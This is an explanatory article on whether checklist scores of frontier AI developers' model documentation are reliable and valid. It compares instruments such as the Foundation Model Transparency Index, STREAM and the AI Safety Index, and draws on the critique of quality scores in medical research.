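# Reliability and validity of checklist scores for frontier AI model documentation

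## What documentation scores are and what they are meant to show

A documentation score is a number or grade that summarises how much an AI developer discloses about its models. An outside organisation, often a university group or a nonprofit, draws up a checklist of questions, called items, marks each item based on what the developer has published, and combines the marks into a composite score. Most of the documents reviewed are model reports, in which developers describe the models they release.

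How far readers can rely on a documentation score depends on whether a second scorer would give the same document the same score, and whether the score measures what it is named for. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from medicine, where researchers have long scored study reports against checklists, and some comes from accounting research on company annual reports.

### Model reports and their readers

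Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the "model card" in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a page or two on what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now publish much longer reports, some of them over two hundred pages. Many are called "system cards", which suggests that they also cover the filters and other safeguards around the model, though companies use the two names loosely. Developers write both kinds of report about their own products.

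Model documentation typically covers the model's intended uses, its scores on standard tests, the results of checks for dangerous abilities and the safeguards. Beyond a legal minimum, the developer decides what to include. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that OpenAI described its mini and nano models as "smaller" and "faster" variants of its flagship. Based on this description, a scorer would mark a checklist item on how a developer's models relate to each other as disclosed. If the next item asked for the number of parameters (the learned numerical values that make up a model), the scorer would mark it as undisclosed unless OpenAI gave the figure elsewhere.

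Readers of these documents want different things from them. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on long experience of corporate sustainability reporting. They write that investors need to know about financial risk, governments about effects on society, civil society groups about effects on people, and AI researchers about whatever informs safety work. Test scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor or a policymaker. Allison-Hope and Wallace conclude that no single report will satisfy everyone. The form that the European Commission (2025) offers model providers also distinguishes between readers. It marks each item for its intended reader, which may be the EU's AI Office, a national authority or a company building on the model.

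A single score is appealing because it saves these people from reading the documentation. A buyer choosing among five suppliers will not read a thousand pages but can quickly compare five scores, and a journalist can compare this year's scores with last year's. Allison-Hope and Wallace list comparability, across companies and over time, among the principles that AI reporting should borrow from older kinds of corporate reporting. Some also hope that scores will change developers' behaviour. Charnock and colleagues suggest that openness may push developers towards better practice because they want to look "best in class". A public ranking shows which developers score highest.

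### What the law requires

Developers began publishing model reports without being legally required to. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. Three sets of rules now directly affect documentation.

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and further duties on the few providers whose models pose what the Act terms systemic risk. The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to meet these duties. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as voluntary. Companies that sign can show compliance by following it, and others must show compliance by other means.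 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

That chapter applies to the most advanced models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory must send the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before placing such a model on the market. This report is a regulatory filing, separate from the public model reports that outside organisations score. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories publish only a high-level summary, and only where needed to reduce risks. Someone scoring public documents will therefore usually not see the fullest account that the European rules call for.

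The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

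California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to check their claims. The disclosure requirements, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, are modest. With each new frontier model, a developer must publish its website, a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own published safety framework. The list does not include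 training data or training compute (the amount of calculation used to make the model). Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

The duties in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), are almost identical but take effect only on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17, 2026, the state's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the act, and that large developers must register by January 1. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with transparency duties, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

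Developers can comply with both the California and New York laws by putting the required information in a model card or system card. These documents began as a voluntary research practice but now have legal consequences, because developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A cautious company lawyer might well prefer short, general wording, which the statutes allow because they require "summaries" without specifying how much a summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues find that SB 53 and the EU Code similarly don't specify what developers should disclose about models used in-house, and they offer a table of example disclosures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, goes further and offers a common standard for internal-use risk reports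 that is meant to suit California, New York and the EU.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical researchers have written documents of this sort, called reporting guidelines, since the 1990s. They list what authors should include when they write up a study. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996 and most recently revised in 2025. It covers randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get which treatment. Its items include, for example, how the investigators generated the random sequence, who knew which treatment a patient was getting, and how many patients dropped out of each group.

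The PRISMA guideline covers systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on a question. STROBE covers observational studies, where researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment, and ARRIVE covers animal experiments. Many journals ask authors to submit, with the manuscript, a completed checklist that gives the page where each item appears.

The guidelines were written because doctors and reviewers kept finding trial reports that left out the facts they needed to judge the trial. CONSORT was meant to get those facts reported and leave the judging to the reader. Researchers soon began using the checklists to score published papers as well, by counting the items each one satisfied, though guideline authors have objected to this. This scoring makes medicine relevant to AI because it has produced a large body of work on what happens when people turn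 a list of disclosures into a number.

The comparison between model reports and journal articles has limits. Editors and peer reviewers review a journal article, its format is fairly fixed, and a trial's investigators have often publicly registered their plan beforehand, so anyone can compare the plan with the paper. A company publishes its own model report, in whatever format it likes, about something it is selling. Findings about scoring itself, such as how often two trained readers disagree over an item, should still apply reasonably well to model reports. It is less certain that findings about how authors respond to a checklist will apply, because companies have different reasons for writing.

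### Completeness and conduct

Reporting completeness is how much of the required information a document contains. Conduct quality is how well people did the underlying work, regardless of what they wrote about it. Almost every dispute about documentation scores stems from the difference between the two.

Two imaginary companies, Aster and Birch, each want to know whether a new model would help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. Aster brings in outside specialists and switches off the model's safeguards so that refusals cannot hide what it can do. It recruits two hundred amateurs and gives a random half of them access to the model. The graders do not know who had access. Aster then writes one sentence about the test in its model report, saying that it tested the model for cyber misuse and found the risk to be low.

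Birch takes forty multiple-choice questions from a public website, where the model has very probably met them during training. It runs them once, with the safeguards on, and counts each refusal as a wrong answer. It sets down all of this in two careful pages, along with the score above which it would have held the model back. A scorer with a five-item checklist would mark the two reports like this:

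| Item | Aster's report | Birch's report |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
| Source of the tasks | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
| Treatment of refusals | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
| Threshold for concern | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
| Result | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Total | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

As a measure of completeness, these totals are correct. As a measure of how well each company tested its model, they are backwards.

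Birch's openness is still useful, because a specialist who reads its two pages will see within minutes that its test was weak, whereas nobody outside Aster can tell that Aster's test was strong. But the specialist learns about the weakness from what Birch wrote under each item, and the score records only that Birch wrote something. Birch gets the same mark for writing "We counted refusals as wrong answers" as it would for describing a sound method.

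An empty item is also ambiguous. If Aster's document doesn't mention refusals, Aster may have handled them well without saying so, it may never have thought about them, or its lawyers may have cut the passage. The scorer sees the same gap in each case. Finding out which happened requires examining the work itself, which is the job of an audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that California passed laws in 2026 setting standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, which the governor's office describes as the first in the country.

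Aster and Birch show that completeness and conduct do not always match, but not how often they differ. Careful teams may also tend to write carefully, in which case a completeness score would carry some information about conduct. Only data can settle whether they do, and the data will be useful only if the terms are clear.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring of the same document gives the same result. For example, a system card might contain the sentence "external experts tested the model". One scorer might give credit for third-party testing, while another withholds it because the developer did not name the experts. If scorers disagree like this on many items, the total depends partly on who scored the card.

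Validity concerns what a score measures, and researchers divide it into several kinds. One of these, construct validity, is whether a score measures the concept it is named after. An index with "safety" in its title would lack construct validity if most of its items covered release dates, supported languages and contact addresses.

Convergent validity is whether different measures of the same concept agree. If transparency indexes from two organisations rank the same developers' model reports in roughly the same order, that is evidence of convergence. The evidence is weaker if one organisation copied half its items from the other, because the indexes would then agree even if the items were badly chosen.

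A score has criterion validity if it matches or predicts an independent measure of what matters. To test this for model reports, auditors could rerun the safety tests that developers describe and check whether the reported results replicate more often for developers with high scores.

A score can be reliable without being valid. Two scorers will rarely disagree about whether a model report gives a release date, so an index of such items would be almost perfectly repeatable but would show nothing about how anyone tested the model. It is harder for a score to be valid without being reliable, because a total that changes with the scorer cannot track anything else very closely. The right test of validity depends on what the publisher claims the index measures. If the publisher claims only that it measures disclosure, the test is whether readers can find the facts in the documents that score well.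 A publisher who presents the same total as a sign of responsible development needs evidence about developers' conduct.

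## How the current scores are built

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the oldest of the current scores, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products.) The index has 100 items worth one point each, and the score is their total. Later instruments differ from it in what they score, who scores it and how they turn marks into a result, so 60 points on one and 60% on another can mean quite different things.

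### Counting what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores each company on one flagship model. Each item is defined by a short question, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate answer. Of the 100 items, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it reports incidents. Typical items are whether the company discloses the amount of compute used in the final training run and whether it has measured how far the training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

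Each item earns one point or zero, and all items count equally, so topics with more items carry more weight in the total score. Computing has nine items and risks have five. A company that discloses everything about its hardware and energy use therefore earns nearly twice as many points as one that discloses everything about the risks it considered.

A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the relevant fact. For example, a company that rents computers from a cloud supplier may not know how much energy it used. Wan and colleagues still award the energy point if the company says it lacks the figure and names the supplier that has it. They are also generally lenient when a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract. A few items reward conduct instead of documentation. A company earns one point for releasing its model's weights and another for running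 a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a transparency report covering all 100 items and had four weeks to do it, with extensions on request. For six others, among them Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the team wrote the report itself from company websites, model cards, research papers and filings with regulators. An AI agent searched the same kinds of sources and found relevant material the team had missed for an average of 13 items per company. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they have no 2025 score.

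Wan and colleagues scored seven companies on documents written for the index rather than on the model reports their customers read. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The team attributes this largely to effort, although companies willing to write a report may already have been more open.

Two team members then separately scored every item for every company. They gave the same score in 89.4% of cases (raw agreement) and settled the other 138 by discussion. Before the team finalized the totals, the companies saw their scores and could correct the record or disclose more. These corrections and disclosures added almost ten points on average.

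| Edition | Companies scored | Items | Who compiled the information | Mean total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Companies (7), index team (6) | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies' reports to the index, which made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 items per company. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions changed. The team kept nine items unchanged, derived 36 from old items by rewording, splitting or merging them, and added 55 new ones.

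Many of the revised items are stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. Wan and colleagues came to think that descriptions as broad as "text generation" were useless. The 2025 item requires a list of the abilities the company specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the change in criteria when it announced the fall in the mean score.

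Some of the fall in scores reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The source of the information also changed for Anthropic and Mistral. Both companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the index team wrote them in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 items would show how much of the drop came from the change in items rather than from the companies.

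IBM's 95 is the highest total in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney share last place in 2025 with 14. Companies earned about half of the points for what happens after release, on average, and just over a quarter of those for what went into the model. The December 2025 edition is still the newest on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

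### Marking a single document

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is much narrower in scope. It applies to the part of a model report about whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Within that part, it covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers, and leaves out experiments in which people attempt a task with the model's help. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) started from a checklist that one of them had written earlier and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Co-author Rishi Bommasani is also a leading author of the Transparency Index.

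The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat each test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's full ability, the results, the human or other performance used for comparison, and the conclusions the developer drew. No test is scored on all 28, because some criteria apply only if people graded the answers, others only if a model did, and others only if there was no human comparison. A scorer marks each test separately, except on the developer's conclusions, which the report may state once for all the tests.

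Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller standard. Meeting the fuller standard earns 1 point, meeting only the minimum earns 0.5, and anything less earns 0. For test size, for example, the minimum is to report the number of questions used in the test. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires reporting the length of the original and how the developer chose the questions.

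McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, regardless of its total points. A report that describes its results in detail but doesn't explain how the developer graded them is therefore insufficient. Partly meeting a criterion earns half a point, but the report still doesn't pass.

A developer gets credit only for what appears in the document itself. For example, it gets no credit for a human comparison if the human scores appear only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. They make an exception for details that might help an attacker. The developer may leave these out if it confirms that it shared them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them.

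McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that STREAM grades the reporting of tests, not the tests themselves, and they warn against treating the grades as a direct verdict on a model's safety. A report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives outside experts enough information to see the flaws. Birch, the imaginary company with the weak but fully described test, could have done well under STREAM if it had been testing for biological misuse.

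McCaslin and colleagues also wanted independent reviewers to reach similar grades in most cases. Five people tried out a draft on two recent model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues then clarified the wording. This was a sensible way to find confusing criteria, but two reports are too few to show how often scorers will disagree on new reports.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, scores the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish on a template from the AI Office. In *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) went through the template field by field and wrote 242 questions about it. One question is whether the provider gives contact details, and another is whether those details lead to something more specific than the company's general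 address.

Every question belongs to one of six categories. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade. Each category also has its own score.

An evaluator scores each question 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights by discussing how important each piece of information was and what would follow if it were missing. The format of a date has a weight of 1. Four questions about the list of the main web domains from which the provider collected data have a weight of 25 each. They cover whether the list is present, accurate, easy to access and easy to read.

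Suppose a provider publishes an accurate list of its domains as a poorly scanned file that readers must request by email. An evaluator might give the list 1 for presence, 1 for accuracy, 0 for access and 0.5 for readability. On this field, the provider would earn all 50 transparency points and 12.5 of the 50 usefulness points. It would get full marks on a yes/no item about whether it discloses its domains.

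The evaluator leaves out questions that do not apply, so a provider that collected nothing from the web loses no points for listing no domains. The weighted scores become percentages of the maximum possible score, and then letter grades from A+ (95% or more) to F (below 25%).

The correctness questions are the hardest to answer from outside because, for example, nobody outside the company can tell whether a list of its web crawlers leaves one out. Blankvoort and colleagues assume for now that an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, so providers get many of these points without independent verification. They also treat a low grade as a sign that the summary probably does not meet the provider's legal duty. Researchers could eventually test that claim against the AI Office's own decisions about the same summaries.

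### Scoring with searches and language models

Human scoring is slow. The 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year, including the design of new items and exchanges with companies. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) instead used software to score 50 models, for less than three dollars in total.

The first step was to look at how developers organise their documentation. Documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, so a program that looked for fixed headings would miss most of this material.

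The paper's own framework has eight sections, which draw on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements and the Transparency Index. The sections on safety evaluations and critical risks together account for 45 of the 100 points. The paper reports 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36, including jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), child safety and the model's release date.

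For each subsection, the software generates search queries and collects passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Based on these passages, three language models separately label the subsection Detailed, Mentioned or Absent, and the majority label is used. "Detailed" means the text is specific and substantive. The software then combines the labels using the weights.

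Unlike STREAM, the Atlas gives a developer credit for information in any public source the search finds. This suits readers who do not care which document holds the information, but it makes the score depend on the search. If the search misses a technical report, the language models may mark a subsection absent even if the report covers it fully.

Mamirov and colleagues report scores of about 80% for xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, and below 60% for most providers. However, xAI tied for last place in the Transparency Index published the same month.

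### Grading safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. It grades leading companies' safety practices in developing and releasing AI, and draws much of its evidence from documentation. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year.

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Several indicators, such as a company's military work and its models' results on outside safety benchmarks, do not depend on the quality of its documents. One of the ten indicators under information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

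Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from model cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protection. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. For the safety frameworks domain, staff used indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of those frameworks, but the index's reviewers did the grading.

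Seven specialists from universities and nonprofits then read the evidence, each for the domains in their own field. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so governance, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

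Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Small differences of opinion can change a grade when a score is near a boundary. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, OpenAI would have reached a C+ if about three of them had raised its grade by one step in a single domain, say from C to C+. Some reviewers skipped some domains, which gave the others more influence there. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C in a domain means the reviewers agreed or were split between high and low grades.

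The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies report and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company like the imaginary Aster, which tested its model carefully but wrote only one sentence about the testing, would probably get a low grade for risk assessment unless it explained itself in the survey. However, reviewers can mark down a well-described test that they think is weak, while a scorer who only counts disclosures cannot.

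### The designs side by side

The same information can count very differently under different instruments. Suppose a developer gives biologists the same questions as its model and publishes the biologists' results only in a separate research paper. The model report gets no credit for the comparison under STREAM. The Atlas software may find the paper and label the subsection on biological risk as detailed because of it. The Transparency Index has no item on human comparisons, and a reviewer for the AI Safety Index may give the paper great weight or none.

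| Instrument | Object scored | Scale | Weights | Scorers | Published reliability evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A company's disclosures, mostly about its flagship model | 0 or 1 per item | Equal | Two team members, then discussion | 89.4% raw agreement in 2025 |
| STREAM | Reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks in one document | 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion | None; a sufficient report satisfies every criterion | Outside readers of the report | Five people tried a draft on two reports |
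| AI Accountability Lab framework | A provider's EU summary of training data | 0, 0.5 or 1 per question | 1 to 25 per question | A human evaluator | None on the methodology page |
| AI Transparency Atlas | Public documentation of a model, wherever the search finds it | Absent, Mentioned or Detailed per subsection | Fixed, with 45% on safety evaluations and critical risks | Three language models, by majority vote | None given with the method |
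| AI Safety Index | A company's safety practices | A+ to F per domain | Each reviewer's choice within a domain; equal between domains | Seven outside specialists | None; individual grades are confidential |

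## What a sum of disclosure items can measure

Most documentation scores come from the same simple arithmetic. If x₁ is the mark for the first item and w₁ is its weight, and so on for a checklist of n items, the total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives every item equal weight, the AI Accountability Lab's framework gives items widely varying weights, and the AI Safety Index applies the weighted-sum formula to domain grades. Anyone can compute such a sum for any list of items, but what it measures depends on how the items relate to the concept in the score's title.

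### Reflective and formative measures

In a reflective measure, such as a vocabulary test, the item scores are effects of one underlying trait. Someone who knows a lot of words will tend to get most of the questions right, so the answers correlate. An examiner could swap ten of the words for ten others of similar difficulty and still measure vocabulary.

In a formative measure, the items together make up the concept. For example, a score for how much upheaval a person went through last year might count a house move, a lost job and a death in the family. These events constitute the upheaval rather than result from it, so there is no reason to expect them to occur together. If the designer leaves out job loss, the score measures a different concept.

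*Position* (2025), which argues that AI systems need their own tests instead of tests made for people, describes both models. In the formative model, the concept is a weighted score of the items, which is the S above.

*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) recommends determining which kind of measure one has by checking the direction of causality, whether the items are interchangeable and vary together, and which outside factors affect them. By most of these criteria, transparency scores are formative. A company becomes more transparent by publishing its training compute. An item on energy use cannot replace one on incident reporting, because they cover different things. Different outside factors also affect different items. A copyright lawsuit, for example, gives a company a reason to hide its data sources but not its bug bounty.

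The evidence on whether items vary together is mixed. In 2023, Stanford CRFM published scores for ten developers on 13 dimensions of transparency. Developers that scored higher on access to their models scored slightly lower, if anything, on usage policy (a correlation of about −0.2). But some developers disclosed more than others about nearly everything. Wan and colleagues think the differences between companies in 2025 mostly reflect how much priority each puts on transparency. If they are right, a single attitude influences many disclosures, and the index is partly reflective.

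### Why Cronbach's alpha is a poor check

Questionnaire designers commonly check their items with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how strongly the items vary together. For k items, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Cronbach's alpha is 0 when the items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances, and it approaches 1 when they all rise and fall together. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. In a reflective measure, a low alpha suggests that some items measure something other than the trait. In a formative measure, it only shows that the items differ from each other, which the designer may have intended.

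Alpha for Stanford CRFM's 13 dimension scores is about 0.86. It is this high because developers such as Meta scored well on most dimensions while Amazon scored badly on almost all of them, and it would have been just as high if the designers had left out an important topic. Choosing dimensions to raise alpha can make a formative index worse. The two dimensions that fit least well with the others are usage policy (what the company forbids users to do) and mitigations (the model's safeguards). Removing them would raise alpha to about 0.88, but a reader worried about misuse would want those two more than most of the rest.

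Researchers who use both reflective and formative measures test them differently. *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of burnout among software developers, reports alpha for reflective measures such as workload. For formative measures, it describes examining the weight of each component and checking whether any components were nearly duplicates. The check for duplicates would be useful for disclosure scores, because a company that decides to keep quiet about its computing will probably withhold compute, energy use and carbon emissions together, and can lose several points through one decision.

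Testing the weights is harder. The burnout study could estimate its weights from data because it also measured burnout, the outcome its components were supposed to explain. A transparency index has no such outcome, so its designers have to choose the weights themselves.

The remaining check is content validity, which is whether the items cover the whole concept and nothing outside it. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* treats this check as useful for reflective measures and mandatory for formative ones. The check requires people to agree on what the concept includes, and they do not agree on what transparency includes.

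### Disputes over the list of items

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), published a week after the first Transparency Index, argued that the index's items defined transparency in a way that suits technology companies. Lambert takes transparency to mean openness in good faith. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, carried the same critique on its blog. The critique's first objection was that the index is presented as a measure of foundation models' transparency but measures how well a company documents a commercial product.

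In the 2023 scores, the ranking of BLOOMZ and Llama 2 depends on which items are counted. BLOOMZ, built by an open collaboration of researchers, averaged 65% across the four dimensions that concern how a model is made (data, labour, compute and methods), while Meta's Llama 2 averaged 50%. But BLOOMZ scored zero on risks and mitigations and 20% on usage policy, and Llama 2 led over all 13 dimensions, by 57% to 52%. Readers who think transparency is about letting others study and rebuild a model would put BLOOMZ first, while those who think it is about informing customers and regulators would want the longer list.

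Still, the index was not biased against open models. Developers that released their models' weights averaged 53% on the items about what went into the model, while the others averaged 9%. The critics object to the definition, so better scoring of the existing items would not resolve their objection.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach had described this kind of dispute in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), a paper that brought the social sciences' tests of construct validity to computer science. They pointed out that fairness is a contested concept, so people who seem to be arguing about how to measure it are often arguing about what it is. They wanted researchers to define the concept first and then argue that their measure captures it. For a transparency index, this would mean publishing a definition of transparency that critics could compare with the items.

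### Compensation and the choice of weights

A sum lets points on one item make up for a failure on another. In the formula, an extra mark on item 1 adds w₁ to the total whatever the other marks are. Because of this property, called compensation, very different documents can receive the same score. With 100 yes/no items, there are about 10²⁹ ways to score exactly 50.

OpenAI and Stability AI finished one point apart in 2023. Their averages across the 13 dimensions round to the same figure, but the two companies had disclosed different things about their models:

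| Dimension | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Stable Diffusion 2 (Stability AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 14% | 57% |
| Methods | 50% | 100% |
| Access | 67% | 100% |
| Capabilities | 100% | 40% |
| Risks | 57% | 14% |
| Mitigations | 60% | 0% |
| Usage policy | 80% | 40% |
| Average of all 13 dimensions | 47% | 47% |

Letting one disclosed fact make up for a missing one does little harm when the two are roughly as useful to the reader. It does more harm when one is worthless without the other, as with a test result whose grading method the developer keeps secret. STREAM avoids the problem by requiring a report to satisfy every criterion fully, so the weakest item decides the outcome. The United Nations uses an intermediate solution for its Human Development Index. Since 2010, it has multiplied the index's parts and taken a root instead of averaging them, so a very low score on one part pulls the result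 down further.

The choice of weights sometimes hardly affects which of two companies ranks higher. In 2025, Anthropic's disclosures satisfied every item that OpenAI's did except the two on bug bounties and on policies for keeping and deleting data. OpenAI could score higher only if those two items together outweighed all the items that Anthropic satisfied and OpenAI did not. For most pairs of companies, however, each discloses things the other does not, and the order depends on the weights of those items.

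Giving every item the same weight is itself a judgement that all items matter equally. It also lets designers give a topic more weight by splitting one question into two. Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005), in *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, write that there is no objective way to set the weights. They applied five sets of weights to one medical checklist, and the order of the studies in the middle of the ranking depended on which set they used.

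An item's weight also differs from its influence on the ranking. If a share p of companies satisfies a yes/no item, the item's variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them satisfy it, 0.09 when one in ten does, and 0 when all or none do. In 2023, 18 of the 100 items were not satisfied by any of the ten developers, so they lowered every total without affecting the ranking. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) deals with this mismatch between an indicator's assigned weight and its share of the variance in the total.

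### Items with opposite effects

Medical researchers used to score the quality of each trial in a review and then check whether higher-scoring trials gave different results. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticized this practice in two commentaries in 1994, one of them titled *Quality scores are useless and potentially misleading*. He argued that a quality score combines unrelated features that may bias a study's results in opposite directions.

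Whiting and colleagues, citing Greenland, explain that a reviewer may find no link between the score and the results because none of the items matters, because one matters but has so little weight that its effect disappears in the total, or because two matter a great deal but their effects cancel out.

Two flaws in a test of dangerous abilities can cancel each other out. Suppose four models would each answer 50% of the questions correctly in a sound test. Leaving the safeguards on lowers the measured result by 20 percentage points, because the model refuses some questions. Including questions the model saw in training raises it by 20 percentage points. A checklist gives one point for switching the safeguards off and one for removing the questions seen in training.

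| Model | Safeguards off | Leaked questions removed | Checklist total | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 2 | 50% |
| B | Yes | No | 1 | 70% |
| C | No | Yes | 1 | 30% |
| D | No | No | 0 | 50% |

Each testing practice shifts the result by 20 points, but the average result is 50% at every checklist total, so the correlation between the total and the result is zero. An analyst who looked only at totals would wrongly conclude that testing practice made no difference. The developer of model D made both mistakes and got the right result only because their effects happened to cancel out.

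With the same data and the same testing, unequal item weights can produce a correlation between the total and the result. When the items are uncorrelated, as they are here, the covariance between the total and the result is the sum of wᵢbᵢVar(xᵢ), where bᵢ is the effect of item i on the result. The effects here are +20 and −20, and both variances are 0.25, so equal weights give a covariance of zero. If the designer makes the safeguards item worth three points, the correlation becomes +0.45, and good practice seems to go with more dangerous models. If the other item is worth three points instead, the correlation is −0.45.

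In 2001, Greenland and Keith O'Rourke argued that quality probably has many dimensions, which may not simply add up. They also showed that weighting studies by quality score will generally bias the combined estimate, even if a single number could capture quality. Suhail Doi has defended quality scores against this criticism. Doi objects that the usual methods ignore information about how good each study was, and that the critics judged scores by how closely they follow the size and direction of bias.

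Greenland's argument applies when someone uses the total to explain or predict something else, such as which companies will have serious safety incidents. It does not apply to an index used only to count disclosures, because a count is correct whether or not the items are related. Whiting and colleagues recommend testing each item separately against the outcome of interest. That is difficult with AI developers because the 2025 Transparency Index covers only 13 companies, too few for a statistical model to separate the effects of 100 items. A researcher could test a few items chosen in advance, or wait until an index has scored many more models.

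### Checklists written for authors

The people who write medical reporting guidelines object to scoring for a different reason, because they never designed their checklists for it. The paper that introduced STROBE, *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement*, says that "the checklist is not an instrument to evaluate the quality of observational research".

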